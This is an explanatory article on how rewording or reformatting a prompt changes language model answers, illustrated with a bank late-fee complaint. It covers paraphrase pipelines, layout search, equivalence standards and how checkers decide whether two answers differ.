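# How Much Language Model Answers Change When a Prompt Is Reworded, and Why It Matters in Audited Work

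## How wording can change a model's answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A prompt is the whole text the model receives, made up of an instruction and the case or question it applies to. The content of the request does most to determine the answer, but its wording and layout also matter. Two prompts are equivalent if they differ in wording or layout but call for the same answer. Wording sensitivity, which many researchers call prompt sensitivity, is how much a model's answers vary across equivalent prompts.

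Suppose a bank uses a model to screen complaints about fees, and the prompt asks whether the bank should refund the fee, YES or NO. One customer writes, "I made my card payment on 3 March, the due date. The bank posted it on 4 March and charged me a $35 late fee. Please refund the fee." The model answers YES. If the customer had instead written, "My card payment was due 3 March and I paid it that day. Bank didn't post it til the 4th, then hit me with a $35 late fee. I want the fee refunded," the model would have answered NO. The dates, the amount and the request are the same in both versions. A change of answer between two equivalent prompts is called a flip.

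Someone who reviews the refusal six months later cannot tell from the file that a more formal letter would have got the money back. The file holds only one complaint, one decision and perhaps a sensible-sounding reason. If another customer with the same dates and the same fee did get a refund, the bank cannot explain the different decisions by the facts of the two cases, which are the same.

Rewording a prompt changes real systems' answers, though not in most cases. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took complaints from a public US database of consumer financial complaints and told two models to rewrite each one in 36 writing styles and keep every fact. The styles varied with the writer's supposed age, education, social status and type of neighbourhood. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back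 for the test, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. The share of complaints with any difference in that decision across the 36 versions was higher, at 22.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Priest had two other models check the rewrites of 40 complaints, and they judged that some rewrites altered a fact. For GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, excluding those rewrites lowered the disagreement rate only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts probably explain little of the disagreement.

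Other tests find no reliable effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model reworded 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or an object, and 262 of the rewrites passed a check by two other models. Across the four models tested, rewording did not reliably change the share of answers that put the living being first. Individual answers could still have changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in that share.

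### From prompt to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, or single characters where nothing longer fits. If "lower" is not in the model's vocabulary, for example, it might be split into "low" and "er". Rewording therefore changes the model's input even when the meaning stays the same. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a clinician who asks for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician, or asks the model to walk through the scan as if for a medical trainee. A colleague would understand these as much the same request, but their token sequences are largely different.

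The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation, and ends with a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four tokens that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

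Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" about a third of the time. Temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 to 95%, while at 10 the four tokens are almost equally probable, at 23% to 27% each. As temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so people often call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

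In principle, greedy decoding always gives the same text for the same model and prompt, but a temperature of zero does not guarantee this in practice, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) points out. A fair test of wording therefore has to allow for randomness between identical runs. Users also may not be able to set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user supplies. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from a model that accepted only the default temperature of 1.

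### Why close calls flip

In the late fee example, suppose the decision rests on a single token, YES or NO, and one wording gives YES a probability of 52% and NO 48%. The lead can be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, which here is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. Log-odds are convenient because they equal the difference between the two tokens' logits, so any change in that difference changes the log-odds by the same amount. Suppose an equivalent prompt shifts the log-odds by 0.1 toward NO, both in this case and for a complaint on which the model gives YES 95%.

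| Original probabilities | Log-odds of YES | After a shift of 0.1 toward NO | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES 52%, NO 48% | 0.08 | −0.02 (YES 49.5%) | Flips to NO |
| YES 95%, NO 5% | 2.94 | 2.84 (YES 94.5%) | Stays YES |

In the close case the probability of YES fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and greedy decoding turned that into a complete reversal. In the clear case, it would take a shift of more than 2.94 to do the same. The figure of 0.1 is only an example, and real shifts vary in size. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure them directly, as the difference between the log probabilities that a model gives to the same next token under two equivalent prompts:

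Δ log π = log π(token | second prompt) − log π(token | first prompt)

A value near zero means the rewording hardly affected that token. Longer answers can diverge more, because each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next one. A difference in the second sentence of a written analysis may therefore change its conclusion.

Lowering the temperature does not fix this. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, so the two wordings of the close case would yield YES 69% and 45% of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt vary less, but the difference between the wordings has grown from 2.5 percentage points to 24. A user can therefore send one prompt ten times, get ten identical answers, and still know little about how the model would have answered an equivalent prompt.

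*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports this pattern in a scientific task where models chose and ranked 20 genes from a fixed table of measurements. Some prompts gave highly stable lists across repeated runs, but small changes in wording changed which genes were selected, and for some models the lists barely overlapped. The two most similar prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may reflect a real difference in the task.

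If flips occur on close calls, a model's own probabilities should give some warning of them. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' confidence during decoding correlated with their stability across prompts. Finding close calls by repetition takes many runs. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) looked for requests that a DeepSeek model approved between 25% and 75% of the time. Four decisions per request produced 65 candidates, but only 24 were still in that range after 34 more decisions on each.

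### The parts of a prompt that can vary

"Wording" covers several different changes, and a test of one says little about the others. The late-fee prompt could vary in at least these places:

| What varies | One version | An equivalent version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the complaint and apply the fee policy. | Apply the fee policy to the complaint below. |
| Question | Should the bank refund the fee? | Should the customer get the fee back? |
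| Source document | The bank posted it on 4 March. | Bank didn't post it til the 4th. |
| Layout | Answer: | ANSWER: |
| Order of options | YES or NO | NO or YES |

Organisations usually write the instruction once, as a template, which is fixed text with a slot for each case. A small edit to the template therefore affects every later case, unlike a customer's wording, which affects only that customer's case. There is also some evidence that templates have more influence. Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 examples from each of several datasets and found that the template typically influenced the logits (the scores a model uses to choose its next word) more than the question did. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not hold for much larger commercial models.

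The source document can vary in the order of its information as well as in its phrasing. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites an earlier clinical study that attributed 8–50% variation in performance to phrasing and 5–18% to the order of information. A small formatting change can also alter how a model reaches an answer without changing the answer itself. In an example from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), two templates differed only in letter case, as in "Answer" and "ANSWER". The model gave the same correct option both times, but an analysis found large differences in how parts of the input combined to produce it.

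Priest compared several kinds of change on the same scale using Jev, a model that returns a probability for each remedy instead of writing text. On average, Jev moved 5.8% of its probability from some remedies to others when the options appeared in reverse order, 9.1% when one model's paraphrase of a complaint was replaced with another model's paraphrase in the same style, and 2.1% when an identical text was sent twice. The effects can also occur together. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a test on questions from the World Values Survey in which every model was sensitive to paraphrase, to the order of the options, and to both at once.

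### Consistency is not correctness

The idea of testing for this comes from software engineering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced invariance tests for language software. A tester makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, such as replacing the city in a complaint about an airline, and counts how often the output changes anyway. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied the same principle to factual knowledge in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. For example, they checked whether a model named the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on".

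Elazar and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy separately because a model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In their tests, a trivial rule that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent of the real models, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs of phrasings and was accurate 48.1% of the time. Like the trivial rule, a useless screening model that answered NO to every complaint about fees would pass any test of wording.

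Consistent answers can also be wrong in professional tasks. On the insurance claims in *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models got the decision to pay or refuse right between 74% and 80% of the time. Even if rewording never changed their answers, at least one decision in five would be wrong. Agreement between different prompts doesn't guarantee that an answer is right either. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) tested a procedure that acts on a model's greedy answer only if a differently worded prompt, or a model from another family, leads to the same one. The strict form of the procedure automated 70% of items but still acted on 16% of the errors. Inconsistency is more informative in one respect, because if a question has only one right answer and a model gives two different ones, at least one of them is wrong.

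### Changes that test something else

A flip counts as wording sensitivity only if the two prompts call for the same answer. If the customer adds that the bank's website was down on 3 March, that is a new fact, and a good system might change its decision. Ribeiro and colleagues call tests of this kind directional expectation tests, in which the tester knows which way the output should move. Priest ran some as a control, and adding a documented bank error and a dollar loss to a complaint made all three systems' decisions more generous, as it should. Supplying a model with past cases and their outcomes, as *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* does, also adds information, so a changed decision there is not evidence of wording sensitivity.

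Pressure and misleading framing are a separate problem. "My manager has already refused this one, please confirm" pushes the model toward NO, and "The customer who failed to pay on time wants a refund" contains a false claim. The right decision may be the same as before, but a model that gives way has responded to what the words mean, which calls for a different remedy. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* similarly separates deliberate positive or negative framing from unintended sensitivity to wording that preserves meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, also set aside adversarial rewording, which is designed to make a model fail, and study how ordinary users naturally vary their phrasing.

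It is not always clear whether a rewording changes a prompt's meaning. Adding "I think" to "I paid on 3 March" makes the statement weaker evidence. Changes in certainty were among those that Priest's checkers flagged most often. Anyone who tests wording needs to check first that the prompts mean the same thing, or they will count justified changes in the model's answer as errors.

### Audited settings

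Faghih and colleagues observe that variation can be acceptable, even welcome, in summarising or creative writing, but many high-stakes workflows need the answer to keep the same meaning when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. This need is greatest in audited settings, where someone independent may later check how a person or system reached a decision and whether anyone can reproduce it. Examples include a bank's complaints desk whose files a regulator or internal auditor can reopen, and a claims department whose refusals may end up in court.

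*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which concerns systems that advise students, argues that an audit trail is unreliable if identical student profiles can receive different recommendations at all. This conflates proof of what happened with assurance that the system would give the same answer again. A good record can supply the proof even when the model's output varies. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) logs the model, its settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and response. A reviewer can therefore verify what went in and what came out, though the tool does not guarantee that a second run would match. Chejarla's procedure likewise lets a reviewer replay the decision from the recorded answers, although the hosted model did not reliably generate the same answers again.

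The other is assurance that the facts of the case decided the outcome, rather than the customer's phrasing. Even a perfect log of the late-fee refusal cannot provide this, because it contains only one of the ways the customer might have worded the letter. To check, someone has to write other versions of the letter with the same facts and run them through the model.

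## Writing prompts that ask the same thing

Every inconsistency rate, the share of cases or pairs of prompts on which answers differ, depends on the prompts being equivalent. If a tester compares 100 pairs of letters and the model's answers differ on 10, the rate is 10%. If a closer reading shows that four of those 10 pairs differ in substance, excluding them lowers the rate to 6 in 96, or about 6%. Mistakes about equivalence can also make the model look better than it is. If a rewrite changes a fact that should change the decision, and the model overlooks it, the matching answers are counted as consistent.

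An equivalence set is an original prompt and the rewordings that have passed the tester's checks. The tester needs a standard for these checks to decide whether two prompts ask the same thing.

### Standards of sameness

By one standard, two sentences are synonymous if they would be true in exactly the same circumstances. This follows from a common framework described in *Questions*, a chapter on the semantics of questions, in which the meaning of a sentence is given by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, adopt this standard for rewording test questions. Questions are neither true nor false, but by a similar rule, two questions are the same if they would have the same complete answer in every possible situation.

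Another standard is entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The bank posted the payment on 4 March" entails "The bank posted the payment in March", but the reverse fails because the second sentence omits the day. Two sentences that entail each other have the same truth conditions. The practical advantage of this standard is that software can estimate each direction separately, and the direction that fails shows whether the rewrite dropped or added information.

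Both standards, if applied strictly, rule out rewordings that most people would accept. For example, "Should the bank refund the fee?" and "Should the customer get the fee back?" can have different answers if somebody other than the bank might repay the customer. But in a complaint addressed to the bank, nobody would read the second question as asking about repayment by someone else.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard, under which a change preserves meaning if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. This allows the paper to test typos, extra spaces and added emotional phrases, which a synonym test would handle badly. On its own the standard is too loose, since "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" are both answered by "Paris". It works in *Brittlebench* because each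 variant is a limited edit of one original question. The standard also requires an answer key, which a complaints desk rarely has. The nearest substitute is to ask whether the bank's policy gives any reason to treat the two letters differently.

Instruction templates need a stricter check than single cases, because two templates must call for the same answer on every case that might fill their slot. "Apply the fee policy to the complaint below" and "Refund the fee if the customer paid by the due date" may call for the same answer on the late-fee letter, but they could call for different answers if a customer paid late because the bank's website was down. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests templates for LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. Human raters in the study judged whether two templates require the same evaluation task, which is a better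 question for templates than whether the sentences are synonymous.

### A paraphrase pipeline, step by step

Faghih and colleagues built their equivalence sets from published test questions in several stages, and discarded any candidate that failed one.

First, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. Each request included one hint about either structure, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or switching between active and passive voice, or tone, such as formal, casual, polite or inquisitive. The model had instructions to keep the question's meaning and intent, and to write naturally and fluently.

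A filter then removed near-copies. It divided the number of words the paraphrase shared with the original by the number of words in the shorter text, and rejected any paraphrase that scored 0.8 or above. For example, if the original is "Should the bank refund the fee?", then "Should the bank refund this fee?" shares five of its six words, so it scores 0.83 and would be rejected. "Should the customer get the fee back?" shares four, counting "the" twice, so it scores 0.67 and would be kept.

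Researchers can choose a different cut-off. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) kept only paraphrases with an overlap below 0.65, which would exclude the second example too if it counted words the same way. A filter like this also changes what the final rate describes, because it excludes one-word edits, the kind an employee tidying up a template is likely to make.

The paraphrases then went through two checks of meaning. GPT-4.1-mini answered YES or NO to whether the original and the paraphrase were interchangeable, carried the same assumptions and could be answered in the same way. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another (entailment), then tested each pair in both directions with a threshold of 0.75. "Should the bank refund the fee and apologise?" ought to fail this second test, because it adds a question about an apology. The test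 is a slightly odd fit, though, since entailment is a relation between statements and most of the texts were questions.

Finally, five people checked the pipeline by judging whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Their judgments matched the pipeline's on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school-level word problems).

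Those figures are high for single pairs but less reassuring for whole sets. GSM8K questions had an average of 8.44 paraphrases each. If every disagreement marked a bad paraphrase that the pipeline had let through, and these fell at random, about 49% of sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^8.44). The real effect is probably smaller, because bad paraphrases are likely to cluster on certain questions and many would not change the answer. But it matters for any measure that counts a whole set as inconsistent when one answer differs.

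Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter version for GSM8K that required a second model to label the meaning as the same. Agreement with the human judgments rose to about 97.7%. On the same assumptions, 10% to 16% of sets would contain a bad paraphrase. The main pattern of their results stayed the same.

They compared each paraphrase only with the original. Because the checks are approximate, two paraphrases could each drift a little from the original in opposite directions and end up further from each other. Perfect checks would rule this out, since two texts that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* avoids the problem by showing raters every pair. An original and four variants then need ten comparisons instead of four, which is manageable for a handful of templates but a lot of work for thousands of questions.

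Automatic paraphrasing can also leave cases out of the sample. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety mechanisms. That loss is negligible for a general test, but a complaints desk that receives abusive letters, or letters about fraud and self-harm, could lose a larger share of its cases, and the missing cases would not be a random selection.

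### Changing grammar by rule

Instead of asking for a free paraphrase, a tester can specify the change. For their grammatical variations, Kostić and colleagues first ran a parser, a program that identifies the subject, object and other parts of a sentence. Rules then determined which changes the sentence allowed, and the software picked one at random. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, carried it out under instructions to keep the content the same. Some of the rules, with examples from the late-fee case, are:

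| Change | What the sentence must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | A subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have" | "The bank posted the payment" becomes "The payment was posted by the bank" |
| Passive to active | A phrase naming who acted | "The fee was charged by the bank" becomes "The bank charged the fee" |
| Moving a clause to the end | A clause as its subject | "That the bank was slow is clear" becomes "It is clear that the bank was slow" |
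| Reordering two objects | A direct and an indirect object | "The bank sent the customer a notice" becomes "The bank sent a notice to the customer" |

The conditions for rewording a prompt prevent particular mistakes, such as adding facts. A tester who put "The fee was charged on 4 March" into the active voice, for example, would have to invent who charged it. Rules also make the results easier to interpret, because the tester knows what changed.

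A sentence can meet every condition for the change to passive and still change meaning. For example, "Two auditors read every file" suggests that the same two people read them all, while "Every file was read by two auditors" allows a different pair for each file. The conditions permit this change, so only the model's instructions or a later check could prevent the error.

### Changing layout by rule

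Layout is the easiest part of a prompt to change without changing its meaning. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that does this using a handwritten grammar. In the grammar, a layout consists of fields, each with a label, a separator and a slot for text. For example, "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]" has two fields.

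The grammar can change a label's capitalization, the characters that follow it, the characters between fields, and the numbering of options, such as (A), [1] or II. It never replaces a label with a synonym, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels. Further rules keep the prompt coherent; for example, if the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

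The aim is to find the spread, which is the model's accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst. Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 examples each would take 320,000 answers from the model. FormatSpread managed with a budget of 40,000 by treating the layouts like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. The search works as follows:

1. For each layout, the software keeps a probability distribution over what its accuracy might be.
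2. It draws a random value from every distribution and picks the layout with the highest draw.
3. It tests that layout on a small batch of new examples and updates the distribution.
4. When half the budget is gone, it starts picking the lowest draw instead, to find the worst layout. It keeps everything it has learned so far.

This method is called Thompson sampling. Promising layouts get most of the tests, but little-tested layouts are still tried occasionally. The distributions are Beta, with two parameters that work like counts of right and wrong answers. If the original layout is 60% accurate, every layout starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 7.5/12.5, or 0.6. If a layout then gets 15 of 20 examples right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of 0.69. In a trial with a budget of 51,200, Thompson sampling came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing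 the tests equally among the layouts came within 4.

Sclar and colleagues ran the search on 53 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and found these spreads on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Spread across layouts, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Top quarter of tasks, at least | 0.148 | 0.292 |
| Largest | 0.562 | 0.876 |

On the median task, GPT-3.5 was 6.4 percentage points more accurate with the best of 320 layouts than with the worst. A typical change of layout would make less difference. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow as testers try more layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

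The two columns are not strictly comparable either. LLaMA-2-70B's answer counted as correct if the right option had the highest probability of all the valid options. GPT-3.5 did not give access to the probabilities this requires, so its written output had to begin with the right answer. The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. In a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under the first method but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under the second.

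These results are for 2023 models. In October 2026 Romanou and colleagues reported a smaller test of layout on newer models, in which they padded the start and end of each prompt with spaces, quotation marks or new lines. Across six multiple-choice tests, the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 1.9 points below its normal level to 1.5 points above it, and that of GPT-5 stayed within 0.8 points of its normal level. These figures suggest that the 2023 maxima are a poor guide to how newer models respond to ordinary changes of layout. They don't show how far sensitivity to layout has fallen, because three kinds of padding are a much milder test than a search through 320 layouts, and averaging over six tests hides extremes.

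### Where equivalence breaks down

Replacing words with synonyms is more likely to change what a prompt asks than altering the layout. Kostić and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct make such replacements and told it to preserve specialist terms. But in one example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed that some motives matter more for survival than others, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities".

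"Ladder of necessities" is close enough as a description, but "hierarchy of needs" is also the name of Maslow's theory, and no textbook uses the new phrase for it. The wrong options changed too. "Expectancy-value", another named theory of motivation, became "Anticipation-benefit". The original question tests whether someone knows the name of a theory, while the new one tests whether they can recognise the theory from an unfamiliar paraphrase of its name. The same option is still correct, so the rewording would pass the same-answer standard. Models may therefore have lost some accuracy under synonym replacement because the questions became harder, not because the models are sensitive to wording.

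Replacing a legal term can cause a more serious problem, because the substitute may have its own legal meaning. In everyday English, cancelling a contract and terminating it are the same thing. In the US Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales of goods, "cancellation" means ending a contract because the other side broke it, and "termination" means ending it for another reason. If a model's answer changes when one word replaces the other, the change may be legally correct.

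Using a broader or narrower word can also change what a prompt asks. *AlienBench* (2026) tests models by having them imagine a creature on another planet, and its five alternative prompts were written by hand. They replace "creature" with "organism" or "living being" but avoid "animal", which would rule out plants and anything stranger. They also avoid "extraterrestrial", because it might push models toward more unusual answers.

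Short words can matter as much as specialist ones. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 prompts with typos, deleted words, or merged and split words. It flagged only five as having lost crucial information. In those five, the changes had damaged expressions such as "greater than", or an "of" or "to" that connected two quantities. Rewording an instruction can also reverse the meaning of its answers, as happened with one template in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026).

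Asking for a different kind of answer changes the task. "Explain the decision", "Explain the decision in one sentence" and "Explain the decision to someone with no financial background" all ask about the same decision, but a good answer to the second may leave out the policy clause that a good answer to the first would cite. The hypothetical MRI prompts in the previous section have the same weakness.

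Whether this matters depends on which part of the output the tester compares. All three requests about the fee should produce the same decision, so a switch from YES to NO would still be a fault, but a clause missing from the one-sentence version would not be. Prompts can therefore be equivalent for the decision but not for the explanation, and a tester has to choose which to test before approving the set.

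### When models write and check the paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the paraphrases and to do the first check of their meaning. If a model uses "cancel" and "terminate" interchangeably when it writes, it will probably also rate them as equivalent when it checks. The separate entailment model offers some protection, but it is general-purpose and may well miss a distinction that only lawyers draw.

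In the stricter test on GSM8K, the number of accepted paraphrases depended on the checker. Requiring GPT-5.4-mini to accept each paraphrase as well cut the number per question from 8.44 to 4.37, so the second model rejected nearly half of what the first had accepted. With GPT-5 as the second checker, 7.30 remained. Some of the rejected paraphrases were probably fine, and the gap between the two newer models shows that they differ on which paraphrases count as the same question.

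Romanou and colleagues also used one model, GPT-4o, to write paraphrases and to rate them, but compared its ratings with those of three human experts. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o matched the experts' rounded average on 83.3% of items. However, about 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, so a checker that approved everything would also have looked good. To help with this, the researchers mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample. Planting errors is an easy way to test whether a checker, human or model, notices bad paraphrases at all. Human checkers also need to know the field, because a general reader might accept a paraphrase such as "Ladder of necessities" that a psychologist would reject.

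Paraphrases can mean the same thing as the original prompt and still not represent how people would word it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) first used paraphrases written by Claude, then repeated some of its tests with paraphrases by Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5 to check whether the results depended on Claude's style. The pattern was the same, so Claude's style is unlikely to explain the results, but models in general may still write differently from people.

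Some evidence suggests that model-written paraphrases are easier for models. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while typos lowered it by 4.3. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved by 1.8 to 3.2 points on paraphrased questions. Models may simply cope well with paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a model's rewriting may standardise the language, or that models may do better on text written by models. GPT-5, however, lost 4.6 to 5.7 points on the same paraphrases.

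Real customers leave out words, misspell them and put the important date in the last line. A pipeline that prompts for natural and fluent rewrites will produce little of this, which is one reason Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the paraphrases are equivalent, because paraphrases that change the meaning can push the measured rate up. A bank could get more realistic variation by giving several people the same list of facts and asking each to write the complaint in their own words. Someone would still have to check that nobody had added or omitted a fact.

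## Deciding whether two answers differ

After running a set of equivalent prompts, a tester has to decide which answers differ. Suppose the bank asks a model how much to refund, and it answers "$35" to one wording and "thirty-five dollars" to another. A person would count these as the same answer, but a program that compares characters would record a flip. A program that only checks whether one answer contains the other would wrongly count "$35" and "$350" as the same. Either error makes the inconsistency rate inaccurate, and the tester may blame the model for it.

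### Same answer or same mark

There are two things a tester can compare. Value scoring compares the answers themselves. Correctness scoring marks each answer right or wrong against a key, then compares the marks. The results can differ, as in this example where the right refund is $35:

| Answer to first wording | Answer to second wording | Correctness scoring | Value scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $35.00 | Stable | Stable |
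| $35 | $25 | Flip | Flip |
| $25 | $25 | Stable | Stable |
| $25 | $70 | Stable | Flip |

In the last row, the model is wrong both times, so its mark doesn't change, but one customer would get $45 more than the other. If a question has only one right answer, every flip in correctness is also a flip in value, so value scoring can never give a lower rate than correctness scoring. For YES or NO questions, the two rates are the same because there is only one way to be wrong.

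With more than two options, the gap between how often a model repeats its answer and how often it gets the same mark can be large. A model that guesses at random among four options, separately for each of two wordings, picks the same option both times only 25% of the time. But it gets the same mark 62.5% of the time, because both guesses are right with probability 1/16 and both are wrong with probability 9/16. Scoring only correctness would make this model look fairly stable.

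Correctness scoring is enough to show whether a benchmark score depends on wording, but explaining why two customers with the same facts got $25 and $70 requires value scoring. Value scoring is also the only choice when there is no answer key. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses it to compare verdicts on moral scenarios. Five models each gave the same two-way verdict on at least nine of ten reworded scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the method would suit a complaints desk.

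### Labels and numbers

Labels are the easiest outputs to compare. Exact matching counts two answers as the same only if every character is the same, so testers usually normalise the answers first by converting them to a standard form. For example, changing capitals to lower case and removing spaces and full stops makes "Yes." match "YES".

If the labels have an order, the tester also has to decide whether a small move counts. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled 1,000 work tasks by their exposure to automation. Across three rewordings of the instructions, the label of exposed or not exposed stayed the same for 84% to 89% of tasks. On a finer scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level. So the same outputs give a disagreement rate of 11% to 16% or of 2% to 4%, depending on the measure. The second measure would not count a single step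 from "apologise" to "pay", though that change matters to a bank.

Numbers need more normalisation, because 0.25, 1/4 and 25% are equal but share few characters. A typical checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form, and tests whether the two values are equal or nearly so. Each step can fail. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them rejected 19% and 25% of rewrites that involved fractions and decimals. For another checker, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after an otherwise identical expression.

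Normalisation can also erase a real difference. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent from a², which would make it match a. One of the checkers Xin tested accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000 because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. With that tolerance, a refund of $10,001 would match one of $10,000, but $35.01 would not match $35. A fixed tolerance of less than a cent would make more sense for money.

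Sometimes a checker crashes and returns no verdict. The checker that accepted 10,001 did this on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, although it accepted every rewrite it judged. Recording these crashes as differences makes the model look less stable than it is, and dropping them removes cases from the sample. It is better to count them separately and read those answers by hand.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), two of these checkers accepted almost no wrong answers to mathematics questions but rejected 5% to 22% of the right ones, depending on the checker and the dataset. Such errors are a particular problem in tests of wording, because rewording a prompt can change how the model writes the same answer. A checker that accepts "0.25" but rejects "1/4" creates a false flip only when the model switches between the two.

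### Short answers and refusals

Exact matching works badly on answers of a few words. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs that a rule-based checker may treat as different, including "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x". Exact matching can also fail on multiple-choice questions, because a model may write out the text of an option instead of its letter. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had judged correct, and found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them. Gemini may have accepted some wrong answers, but that probably doesn't explain most of the rejections.

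A partial remedy is to measure how many words two answers share, usually with word-level F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. "Fifty years" and "50 years" mean the same thing but score only 0.5, because they share one word and have four in total. "Refund the fee" and "Don't refund the fee" score 0.86, although they have opposite meanings.

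Testing whether each answer entails the other, as described for prompts in the previous section, compares meaning more directly. The tester must first turn a short answer such as "4 March" into a full statement. The test is also too strict when one answer is more detailed than the other. If the question was only about the day and one answer adds the year, the result is a false flip.

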